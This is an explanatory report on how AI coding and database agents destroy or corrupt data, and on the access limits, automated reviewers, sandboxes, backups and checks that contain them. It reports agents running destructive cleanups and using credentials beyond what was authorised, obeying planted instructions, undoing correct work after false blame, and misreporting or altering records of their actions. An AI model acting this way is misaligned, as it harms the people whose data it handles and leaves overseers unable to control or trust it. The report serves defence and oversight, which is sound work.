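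A backup stored in the same place as the data is easy to lose. Across the nine systems, 392 trials under the default account ended in permanent loss. In 215 of them, the only protected rows lost were in the backup copy. In 154 of those 215, the task had told the agent to remove everything except the tables on a list, which didn't include the backup. In the other 61, the agent deleted the copy or its contents to free space. No original orders were missing in these 215 trials, but the company would have had no copy to restore from after another mistake. PocketOS also kept its backups with its data.

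*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that no credential available to an agent be able to delete, rewrite or replace backups, or shorten how long the company keeps them. The agent may still check whether the latest backup succeeded. The book's only direct evidence for this advice is two practitioners' anecdotes, but the 215 trials support it.

A company also cannot rely on the agent to explain what needs restoring. At least 20 percent of the trials that caused damage ended without a usable account of it, usually because the agent ran out of turns before it wrote a report. Comparing the database with a backup is more reliable.

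### How far the results apply to stronger models

The experiment has serious limits. The researchers tested six small models on one laptop. Each database had only 12 main tasks, and repeated runs of the same task usually ended the same way, so the 432 trials provide much weaker evidence than 432 independent trials would. The figures for original rows, which matter most here, come from an analysis the researchers added later. A planned human check of the scoring didn't produce usable results.

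The researchers registered seven hypotheses in advance, and four failed their tests. Two others passed largely because of how the experiment was set up. The seventh was that attempts at damage vary more between databases than between models. Its measure counted deletions and updates that the tasks had requested. When the researchers corrected some of the measure's gaps and looked only at the hazardous tasks, the result became inconclusive.

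The choice of model affected permanent loss about as much as the choice of database. Under the default account, losses ranged from 3.0 to 16.8 percent across the four main models and from 0 to 15.5 percent across the nine databases. The model with the fewest losses, Granite-4.1-8B, also completed the fewest routine tasks on PostgreSQL and MySQL, so it may have been safer partly because it did less.

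The team makes LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and also sells a commercial product, which it says played no part in the study. It has published its code and trial records. LibreDB Studio has a read-only mode, so the team has some interest in showing that restrictions work. The finding that standard restrictions barely protected original rows on four systems doesn't serve that interest.

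*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) set 106 repair problems on live PostgreSQL databases. The eight systems tested, six built on leading general models and two specialised database agents, fixed the problem in 19.6 percent of runs and did so safely in 12.4 percent. The best system made safe repairs in 17.9 percent of runs, compared with 93.4 percent for a human database administrator. If the safe runs are a subset of the successful ones, more than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety rule. But most runs failed because the agent didn't fix the fault, which is different from destroying data. *DiagDBench* (November 2026), which used 454 test cases on two database systems, also reported persistent limits in agents' ability to diagnose and repair databases.

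*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 716 tasks in software projects. Some tasks were designed to lead the model to reset a whole database when a smaller change would do. Even the best model took a harmful action in more than 54 percent of runs. Every task contained a trap, so the rate in ordinary work should be far lower.

OpenAI tests whether its models can finish a task without overwriting other people's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting them in 83 percent of cases, but both avoided it and did the task correctly in only 44 percent. When the model was used inside the company, a user authorised it to delete three named virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking. In another case it copied stored credentials that the user hadn't authorised it to use. Kaya's small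 models did much the same with the planted credential.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes the model as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, though this summary gives no figure. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of injected instructions in outside content, up from 96.23 percent. On difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the absence of failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable in every setting.

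A company that uses a current leading model should therefore expect fewer mistakes than Kaya's agents made, and probably far fewer cases of obeying a planted note. The findings about the databases still apply, because they don't depend on which model wrote the command. PostgreSQL will run a DELETE from any account that has permission, and it can't undo a committed DELETE without a backup.

### A setup for the distributor

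The support desk only looks up orders, so the assistant doesn't need its current password, which allows changes to every table. The distributor should take the steps below in order.

1. **Give the assistant a read-only copy.** The copy should contain the orders tables but not payroll, and the assistant's account should only be able to read it. The distributor then cancels the old password. The copy is not a backup, because it follows the live database, and a mistaken deletion there will reach it within seconds. Read-only access also doesn't make the answers right. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), a March benchmark of realistic questions that span several databases, found that the best agent answered 57 percent correctly on the first try.

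2. **Add a narrow write role only if the desk needs one.** Suppose the desk later wants the assistant to mark orders as returned. With general permission to UPDATE the table, one faulty command could mark every order. A stored function, which is a small program inside the database, is safer. It accepts one order number and changes that order's status to "returned". The assistant's account can run the function but can't use UPDATE, DELETE, TRUNCATE or DROP directly. Someone should try all four on staging to confirm that the database refuses them. The assistant can still mark the wrong order, but each call affects only one.

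3. **Put the backup under separate ownership.** It should be in a different cloud account, with a credential that isn't stored on any machine the assistant uses. The person responsible for the backup should not be the person who manages the assistant, so that one mistake or stolen password can't affect both.

4. **Test a restore.** Once a month, someone restores the latest backup to an empty server, counts the orders, checks the date of the newest one and records how long it took. GitLab discovered that several of its backup methods were not working only when it needed them. On MySQL or MariaDB, the test should include the database's user accounts.

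The distributor also has to decide how often to back up its database. Suppose it takes 30 orders an hour between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., and something deletes the orders table. The table below compares a nightly 2 a.m. backup with hourly backups on the hour.

| Time of deletion | Lost with nightly backups | Lost with hourly backups |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. | 1.5 hours, 45 orders | 30 minutes, 15 orders |
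| 1:20 p.m. | 5 hours 20 minutes, 160 orders | 20 minutes, 10 orders |
| Just before 6 p.m. | 10 hours, 300 orders | 1 hour, 30 orders |

If staff need five minutes to find and re-enter each order, recovering from the worst case takes 25 hours of work with nightly backups and 2.5 hours with hourly ones. A continuously archived change log, like the one in the PostgreSQL test, can reduce the loss to the last few minutes. The distributor has to keep the log with the separate backup, because a log on the server the agent damages may be lost with the data.

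## Controlling access to files and commands

A coding agent on an employee's computer usually runs with all of that employee's permissions, so it can delete or overwrite any file the employee could. Companies try to prevent this by setting restrictions in the software that runs the agent and by having people approve commands. But many restrictions are based on a command's wording, and people who see hundreds of requests stop reading them. Newer designs run the command first, show what it changed, and keep the change reversible until someone accepts it.

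Suppose the book distributor's only developer uses a coding agent to maintain the program that copies delivery statuses into tickets each night. The agent runs on the developer's laptop, which also holds the price lists and a password for the company's cloud account.

### What happened in 290 reported cases

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this problem, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run without approval.) Of these reports, 205 came from GitHub users and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

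The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as flaws with no demonstrated effect. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's work.

Of the 207 cases of harm or demonstrated attack, 44 percent involved overwriting, in which agents emptied files or replaced working code with placeholders. Deletion accounted for 39 percent, and 17 percent involved leaked secrets such as passwords. A company that guards only against deletion therefore misses the largest group. In 42 percent of cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

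Of the cases with a known outcome, 40 percent were not fully recoverable (23 percent were total losses and 17 percent partial). Another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 percent were easy to reverse. Serious cases are probably over-represented, as in the other collections of reports.

Zhong and colleagues also assigned causes to all 290 reports, often more than one per report.

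| Source of the problem | Reports | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 (58%) | Pursued the wrong goal (76), went further than asked (50), ignored an instruction (38) |
| Harness | 218 (75%) | Fixed rules that didn't suit the task (130), rules that didn't cover shell commands (77), filters that judged only wording (52) |
| User | 105 (36%) | Approved everything automatically (80), approved a request that didn't show its effect (31) |

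The table may overstate the share of cases caused by the harness, the software around the model, because it includes 83 flaws without demonstrated harm, and reports of such flaws usually concern the harness. The researchers also built a replacement for the restrictions they criticise, which is another reason for caution. Still, the model was at fault in only 168 cases, so a better model would not have addressed the other 122. Prompt injection contributed to only 21 cases.

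### How often agents choose a harmful command

Reports can't show how often agents make such mistakes. SABER, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, includes a trap in every task and measures how often models fall into it.

| Trap | Average of 13 models | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has planted instructions in the project's files or a tool's output | 70.1% | 43.7% |
| An ordinary request can be met in a risky way, with no attacker involved | 68.3% | 60.2% |
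| The project contains a warning that the request would be unsafe there | 82.5% | 63.1% |

Overall, harmful-action rates ranged from 54.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 84.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1. These rates exclude runs in which the model did no harm but failed at the task or refused it unnecessarily. Across all runs, Opus caused harm in about 47 percent. Opus resisted planted instructions better than it avoided its own risky shortcuts.

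The scores are probably too high. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revised SABER's scoring because it had counted some harmless runs as harmful. The models tested are also no longer current. But the high rate for the third trap is a reason not to rely on a note in the project folder saying "this is the live system".

### Three common restrictions

Agents usually reach files through the harness's built-in tools for reading, editing and searching, or through its shell tool, which can run almost any program.

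**Rules on built-in tools** are reliable for those tools because the harness carries out each operation itself and can refuse to open a given file. The rules do not cover shell commands, which run as separate programs. If the distributor's developer blocks the file-reading tool from reading the cloud password, a shell command may still be able to read it.

**Command filters** allow or refuse shell commands that match certain patterns. They have the same weakness as database denylists, since many differently worded commands have the same effect. The same command can also have different effects. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean`, which normally removes files a program can regenerate. A file in the project determines what it deletes, and in one of their examples that includes the source code and its history. Adding patterns doesn't solve this, and several of the six popular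 harnesses that Zhong and colleagues examined shipped with more than 100 default rules each.

**Sandboxes** use the operating system to limit which files a command can touch, however the command is worded. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent Codex normally works in a sandbox limited to the current project, with network access off. A sandbox is much stronger than a filter, but its limits rarely match what the work requires. Many leave too much exposed, while tighter ones block legitimate tests and builds, and users tired of repeated requests to run blocked commands outside the sandbox may turn it off. Even a well-fitted sandbox can't stop the distributor's agent from ruining the delivery program, because the agent has to be able to edit it.

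Users also loosen rules for one job and forget to restore them. In one of the 290 reports, a user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

A sandbox is still worth having because much of the reported harm extended beyond the project. The distributor should keep the cloud password and price lists outside the sandbox. The files inside need a separate backup, as the database does, because git normally keeps a project's history in the project folder, where an agent can delete it along with the files.

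### Approval fatigue

Many harnesses ask a person for approval before running a risky command. If the requests come too often, people approve them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do read some requests critically. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

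Anthropic had a research firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

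Anthropic sells the reviewer that performed best in this comparison. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. The low catch rate may not apply to an engineer watching a live database, but the decline over a session fits what Zhong and colleagues found in users' reports.

An invented example illustrates how much fatigue could matter. The distributor's agent makes 6,000 requests a month, or 300 on each of 20 working days, and 12 of the 6,000 would do serious harm. A developer who reviews all 300 requests a day spends ten seconds on each and catches 10 percent of the harmful ones. A developer who reviews only the five irreversible commands a day spends two minutes on each and catches 75 percent.

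| Arrangement | Requests the developer reads in a month | Harmful commands that run |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every command | 6,000 | 10.8 |
| Ask only about irreversible commands, with all 12 harmful ones among them | 100 | 3 |
| The same, but the harness wrongly treats 3 of the 12 as reversible | 100 | 5.25 |
| Automated review that catches 80 percent | Few | 2.4 |

Asking the developer about five commands instead of 300 also cuts reviewing time from 50 minutes a day to ten. This arrangement would do worse than asking about every command only if the harness misjudged at least 11 of the 12 harmful commands.

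The benefit depends on the developer using the extra time well. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate was 5 percent for a tired reviewer and 17 percent for a fresh one. At those rates, 11.4 harmful commands would run in the first arrangement and about 10 in the second. Fewer requests would help only a little, so each request also has to include information the reviewer can use to judge the command.

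### What a reviewer needs to see

Most products ask for approval by showing the raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative form of request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to show more information. They had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a report. The request looked fine, but the agent had built the report from the full invoice records.

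| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

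Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from organising them is uncertain, because the adjusted results are consistent with no difference. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A developer who sees one harmful command in 500 would probably do worse.

Even when a system asks for approval of the right actions, people may let an unwanted one through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 60 percent of those seven. In a second group, an automated reviewer referred all seven to the participants, along with three ordinary actions, and people blocked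 54 percent of the seven. Some of the seven were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, but 36 percent of the second group let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only 40 percent. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", rather than "allow" or "never". When asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. The result still suggests that the distributor should prohibit actions the agent never needs, such as deleting cloud storage, and save "ask" for those it sometimes needs.

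### Automated review in current products

With automated review, a second model decides whether a command may run. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and began extending it to most of its other Claude apps in late October. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing within the project skip the check. The reviewer checks most other actions, including shell commands that the user's own rules don't already allow. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

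OpenAI's version reviews only the actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by Codex. 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer the other 720. The reviewer examined them instead and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask a person in three.

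The published error rates vary widely.

| Test | Product | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its task, and 10,000 ordinary actions | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
| Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its task, and real requests that users had approved | Codex | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
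| | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |
| Those actions again, with the permitted scope stated | Claude Code | 8% | 2% |
| | Codex | 20–26% | 3% |
| | Qwen Code | 20% | 2% |

The first two rows come from the vendors. Because Claude Code's miss rate is based on 52 cases, the true rate in such situations could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 percent. The other figures come from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested the three products independently.

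The miss rates on ambiguous requests are high mainly because the reviewers lacked information. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old test files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The benchmark counted deleting a colleague's files as unauthorised, but nothing in the request ruled it out. The same was true of 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions. A human reviewer who saw only the request would also have had to guess.

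Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request limiting it, for example, to files in the test area that belonged to a named user and component. Both kinds of error fell, and when the agents repeated the tasks with these limits, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. The researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answers, so they were complete and correct, while limits written by a busy developer may not be. Stating the scope still takes little effort. The distributor's developer can write "delete only the log files in the test folder that are more than 30 days old" instead of "clean up the logs".

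Some errors remained even then. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk but approved 16 of them, usually because it rated the effect as small or reversible. Reviewers can also be inconsistent. In three runs on the same 24 unauthorised actions, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16.

Neither vendor presents automated review as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production. Automated review and human approval work well together. The distributor can leave routine commands to the reviewer and have the developer approve the few that touch the live system. Claude Code supports this by applying a company's own "deny" and "ask" rules before the automated check.

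### Holding changes until someone accepts them

All these methods are used to allow or block a command before it runs, when nobody has seen its effects. Zhong and colleagues built an alternative called YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real files. For example, the distributor's agent could rebuild the delivery program on YoloFS.

1. The agent runs the build command without asking. YoloFS stores every change separately, so the agent sees the new versions but the real files stay as they were.
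2. If the command tries to read something sensitive outside the project, such as the cloud password, YoloFS pauses it and asks the developer about that file. The developer's answer can become a rule for later commands.
3. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way.
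4. At the end, the developer reviews the combined changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

The researchers tested Claude Code with and without YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

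In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal. One script had deleted the source folder after copying it elsewhere, and two had replaced configuration files. The real files were still intact, so a developer could have rejected the changes, but nobody tested whether developers would notice. The projects had at most 41 lines of code. In a large project, a developer could easily miss one deleted file among thousands of legitimate changes, and a tired one might accept the whole list.

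The team also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying a file or searching a folder.

| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Requests to the user per task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's permission requests, although Codex did equally well with an ordinary sandbox. The count includes only requests that made the agent wait, so it leaves out the final review. YoloFS moves some of the reviewing to the end of the session, when the developer can see actual changes instead of commands.

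Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, uses a separate model to judge those changes. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and sends the model a short report of what the command read, changed and tried to contact. If the model rejects what the command did, Caper restores the earlier state. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems, including YoloFS and Claude Code's automated review.

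| Test | Harmful outcomes with Caper | With the six other systems |
|---|---|---|
| 682 SABER tasks, with the revised scoring | 6.7% | 14.8–21.2% |
| 102 tasks with damage hidden inside a tool | 7.8% | 35.3–94.1% |

Caper blocked only 1 percent of harmless tasks that looked identical to the 102 dangerous ones. Caper's team designed those 102 tasks, and their hidden damage favors a system that observes effects, as Caper does. The comparison also puts YoloFS at a disadvantage because its last safeguard is human review, which an automated test presumably lacks. But Caper also did best on the SABER tasks, which came from another team.

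Neither YoloFS nor Caper can undo what an agent does outside the computer. Restoring the local files won't reverse a sent email, a change to a remote database or the deletion of cloud storage. YoloFS can block access to a password file, but it can't take back a password that the agent has already read and sent. Caper therefore keeps the network off while it tests a command, which prevents much useful work unless the company permits particular addresses.

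For remote systems, the distributor depends on the safeguards each service offers, such as the delayed deletion some cloud providers have introduced. It is safer for the agent to prepare commands and a person to run them, as Grigorev arranged at DataTalks.Club. The cloud credentials can then stay on a different computer from the agent.

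## Detecting corrupted data and responding to an incident

Some mistakes will get past every restriction, and the company then has to work out what changed. This is fairly easy after a deletion, because something stops working, but corrupted data can go unnoticed for weeks while staff keep using it. To find it, a company needs checks that don't rely on the agent's own report of what it did. Restoring a backup is often the wrong way to repair the data.

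### Why corruption can be worse than deletion

Silent corruption also spreads. If the assistant changes discounts by mistake, the book distributor's staff bill and reorder using the wrong values. Every new backup also contains the mistake, so a company that keeps seven nightly backups has no good copy left after a week.

| Form of corruption | How it could happen at the distributor | Why nobody notices |
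|---|---|---|
| Placeholder or invented record | A new bookshop's phone number is missing, so the assistant enters a made-up one | The field is full and in the right format |
| Overwritten field | While changing an address, the assistant replaces the delivery notes with a shorter version | The record still looks complete |
| Reversed correction | A clerk fixed a wrong book price in March, and the assistant puts the old one back from an outdated list | The old price was once the accepted one |
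| Change to too many rows | A discount meant for 25 shops goes to 400 | Each discount looks plausible by itself |

Wrong figures can also come from a query that only reads data. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes queries that run without an error but group the figures by the wrong field or leave out a filter. The agent may report that it excluded trial accounts when the query included them. If the distributor then orders stock based on such a total, the mistake ends up in its records.

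Small errors also add up. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields, using pairs of edits in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order, which would restore the original ledger if done perfectly. The researchers ran ten such pairs in a row and scored how closely the result matched the original.

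| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

These were the three best models. Across all 19, documents lost about half their content or accuracy by the end. The errors were few but severe, so someone who spot-checked a paragraph could easily have missed them. Giving four of the models tools for editing files and running code made their results slightly worse.

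Newer models have since replaced all three, and a real user would probably have caught some errors between edits. The tasks also required the models to reorganise whole documents. The results vary greatly with the material, as most models handled Python code without loss. The study gives the distributor a reason to provide the assistant with a function that changes one field, because an assistant that rewrites a whole record can damage the rest of it.

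### A price update that reaches the wrong shops

Suppose the distributor has let its assistant change discounts. At 10 a.m. on a Monday, the sales manager asks it to give the 25 shops in a buying group a discount of 42 percent. The assistant selects the shops by region instead:

`UPDATE shops SET discount = 42 WHERE region = 'North'`

This changes the discounts of 400 shops, 375 of which should have kept the ones they had. Of those 375, 315 had a discount of 38 percent and 60 had negotiated 45 percent. The assistant correctly reports that the buying group now has its new discount.

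Nine days later, at 10 a.m. on a Wednesday, the owner of a shop that should get a 45 percent discount queries an invoice. The distributor takes 30 orders an hour for ten hours each working day, so 2,100 orders have come in since the mistake, and 630 of them went out at the wrong discount. Sales staff have also agreed new discounts with ten of the 315 shops since the mistake.

The last good backup dates from 2 a.m. on the Monday of the mistake. If the distributor keeps only seven nights of backups, that one is already gone. If it still exists, restoring it would remove all 2,160 orders since 8 a.m. that day. Those orders are valid, and re-entering them at five minutes each would take 180 hours.

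| Repair | Shops with a wrong discount afterwards | Valid orders lost |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the backup over the live database | 35: the 25 intended changes and the ten later ones | 2,160 |
| Set all 375 shops to 38 percent | 70: the 60 that had 45 percent and the ten later changes | None |
| Restore the backup to a separate server and copy back the old discounts, except where someone has changed them since | None | None |

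The third repair needs a record of later changes, because one of the ten shops could have negotiated a discount of exactly 42 percent. Without that record, staff might assume that any shop still at 42 percent needs its old discount back.

The invoices also need correcting. Suppose the average order has a list value of €500, and the discount was too large on 540 of the 630 orders and too small on the other 90. The distributor undercharged the first group by €20 an order, or €10,800, and overcharged the second by €15 an order, or €1,350. It owes the second group the €1,350, and has to decide whether asking the first group for the €10,800 is worth annoying them.

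### Agents that damage correct work when someone blames them

The sales manager should be careful about how they raise the problem with the assistant, because a mistaken complaint can lead it to undo correct work.

In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (September 2026), Mao, Qian and colleagues tested how agents respond to false suggestions that correct work has caused a problem, using 365 tasks in six fields. The agent had either just done the work itself or taken it over along with its supporting records. The false suggestion then appeared in a message, a file or the agent's own notes, and didn't prescribe a fix. The facts that would have settled the matter were in a system the agent couldn't reach, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

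The researchers measured damage by replaying later events against the final state. In one task, they checked whether 60 secure connections to a website still succeeded. They ran 14 models in Claude Code, and the table shows seven.

| Model | Runs in which it accepted blame | Runs in which it damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
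| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and made the damaging change. Stronger models often cited evidence that the work was correct and damaged it anyway, as Claude Opus 5 did in 11.5 percent of its runs. In the website task, someone presented as an infrastructure leader blamed a fault on a security certificate setting. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, then removed it. Three other models kept the setting and asked for the certificate provider to check.

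The source of the accusation and the harness also affected how often agents did damage. When the accusation was in the project's own instruction files, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7 percent of runs. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27 percent of runs in Claude Code and 43 percent in OpenCode, another coding agent.

Mao and colleagues tried three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses. Without the remedies, the two models damaged work in 42 percent of runs.

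- A written rule told the agent to produce new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. Damage fell to 13 percent of runs.
- The harness blocked destructive calls until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time. Damage fell to 12 percent.
- The harness blocked those calls only when the recent transcript showed signs of a false confession or ignored evidence. Damage fell to 11 percent of runs, and the measured harm fell by 74 percent.

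Every accusation in the study was false, so an agent that never undid anything would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't measure how often these remedies would make an agent defend work that really was wrong. The damage rates are probably higher than an ordinary company would see, since no person approved individual actions and every run contained an accusation.

The distributor can still use the finding. The sales manager should give the assistant a read-only token, the disputed invoice and a narrow request to list every shop whose discount changed on that Monday and to change nothing. This is safer than telling the assistant that it broke the discounts and asking it to fix them.

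### Why the agent's own report isn't enough

Even that list needs checking because, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", it isn't independent evidence of what changed.

In *Remediation*, Vanlightly retells a user's account of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The user asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked, and its move commands destroyed the files one by one. It then found the original folder empty and reported that stage as complete. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that such an agent should perhaps not attempt repairs, because it could do more damage.

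At least a fifth of the database trials by Kaya and colleagues that caused damage ended without a usable account of it. The agent carried on unaware in 68 percent of the file-misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Replit's agent wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible.

In rare cases an agent may also tamper with the record. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of OpenAI agents that escaped a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. A support assistant is very unlikely to do this, but a log the agent can't edit protects against it at little cost.

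### Checks that don't depend on the agent

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is a rare record of how long silent failures last. Wu, an independent researcher, documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal AI assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, the system stored an error page instead of data, and the model turned it into a report about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened.

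The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automated checks, yet a person reading the output noticed roughly 70 percent of the failures. Wu selected only incidents that had gone unnoticed at first, so the 70 percent figure doesn't measure how well the checks work in general. The incidents also come from a single system, and Wu classified them with the AI model that had helped build it. Still, one failure lasted 60 days, which is a reason to keep some backups for longer than a month.

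The distributor could use four kinds of check. The discount mistake shows what each can do.

| Check | Would it have caught the discount mistake? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the data before and after each task | Yes: 400 discounts differ and the request named 25 | Errors that were already there |
| Totals that must balance | No: the invoices agree with the wrong discounts | Any error that affects both sides equally |
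| Row-count alert | Yes, if the limit is below 400 | A wrong change to one row |
| A log tied to a person and a task | Not by itself, but it leads straight to the request | Errors that nobody looks for |

A program can save the important columns before the task and list every difference afterwards. Someone who knows the purpose of the task then reads the list. For a large change, the number of differences and ten random examples may be enough.

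Balancing totals, an old bookkeeping method, can reveal corrupted records. The invoices marked as paid on a given day should add up to the money that reached the bank. If the assistant wrongly marks 60 invoices as paid, the two totals differ that evening. The bank's figure is useful because the assistant can't change it.

A row-count alert needs a limit for each kind of task. The distributor might allow one row for a ticket update and 50 for a discount change, and hold any larger change until a person approves it.

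The log should record who asked, the request, the exact statement, the number of rows and the old values. The distributor could then use the old values to repair the discounts without a backup. Another method that Vanlightly suggests also makes this possible, by adding each change as a new entry and never overwriting the old one. The shop's discount is then the latest entry, and adding a correct entry cancels a bad one.

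Database rules can reject some bad values, such as a discount above 60 percent or an order without a customer. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) argues that the database is the last point at which software can reliably stop an invalid change, because agents often write code for one task and then discard it. In a small test with rules that the database didn't enforce, models added their own condition to the command in 40 of 60 trials. A command like that can finish without an error and write nothing, so the missing record can go unnoticed. A database rule produces a visible error, but it can't catch a plausible wrong value, such as an incorrect discount of 42 percent, which is within the limit.

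Checks can also fail silently. Wu found 67 checks that had done nothing for months, and now breaks things on purpose to see whether each alert fires. The distributor can do this on staging by changing 400 discounts and waiting for the alert.

### Responding to an incident

The first steps prevent further damage and protect the evidence. Only then should anyone start repairing.

1. Stop the agent from outside. End its session or block it in the harness, because it may ignore a message telling it to stop. Pause anything that uses the suspect data, such as tonight's invoices, along with the job that deletes old backups.
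2. Revoke its tokens in the systems that accept them. Include longer-lived tokens and any other credentials the agent could have read. Disable its accounts but don't delete them yet, since deleting an account can remove its history.
3. Preserve the logs. Copy the harness's record of tool calls and the database's change log to a place the agent can't write to. The AI supplier may hold other logs, so ask it in writing to keep them.
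4. Establish the changes independently. Compare the current data with a backup from before the incident, and review everything the agent did with the same credentials. The complaint that revealed the problem may concern only one of several mistakes.
5. Restore the backup to a separate server and check it there. If the agent deleted a table ten minutes ago, a full restore may be best. If the corruption is days old, copy back only the damaged values.
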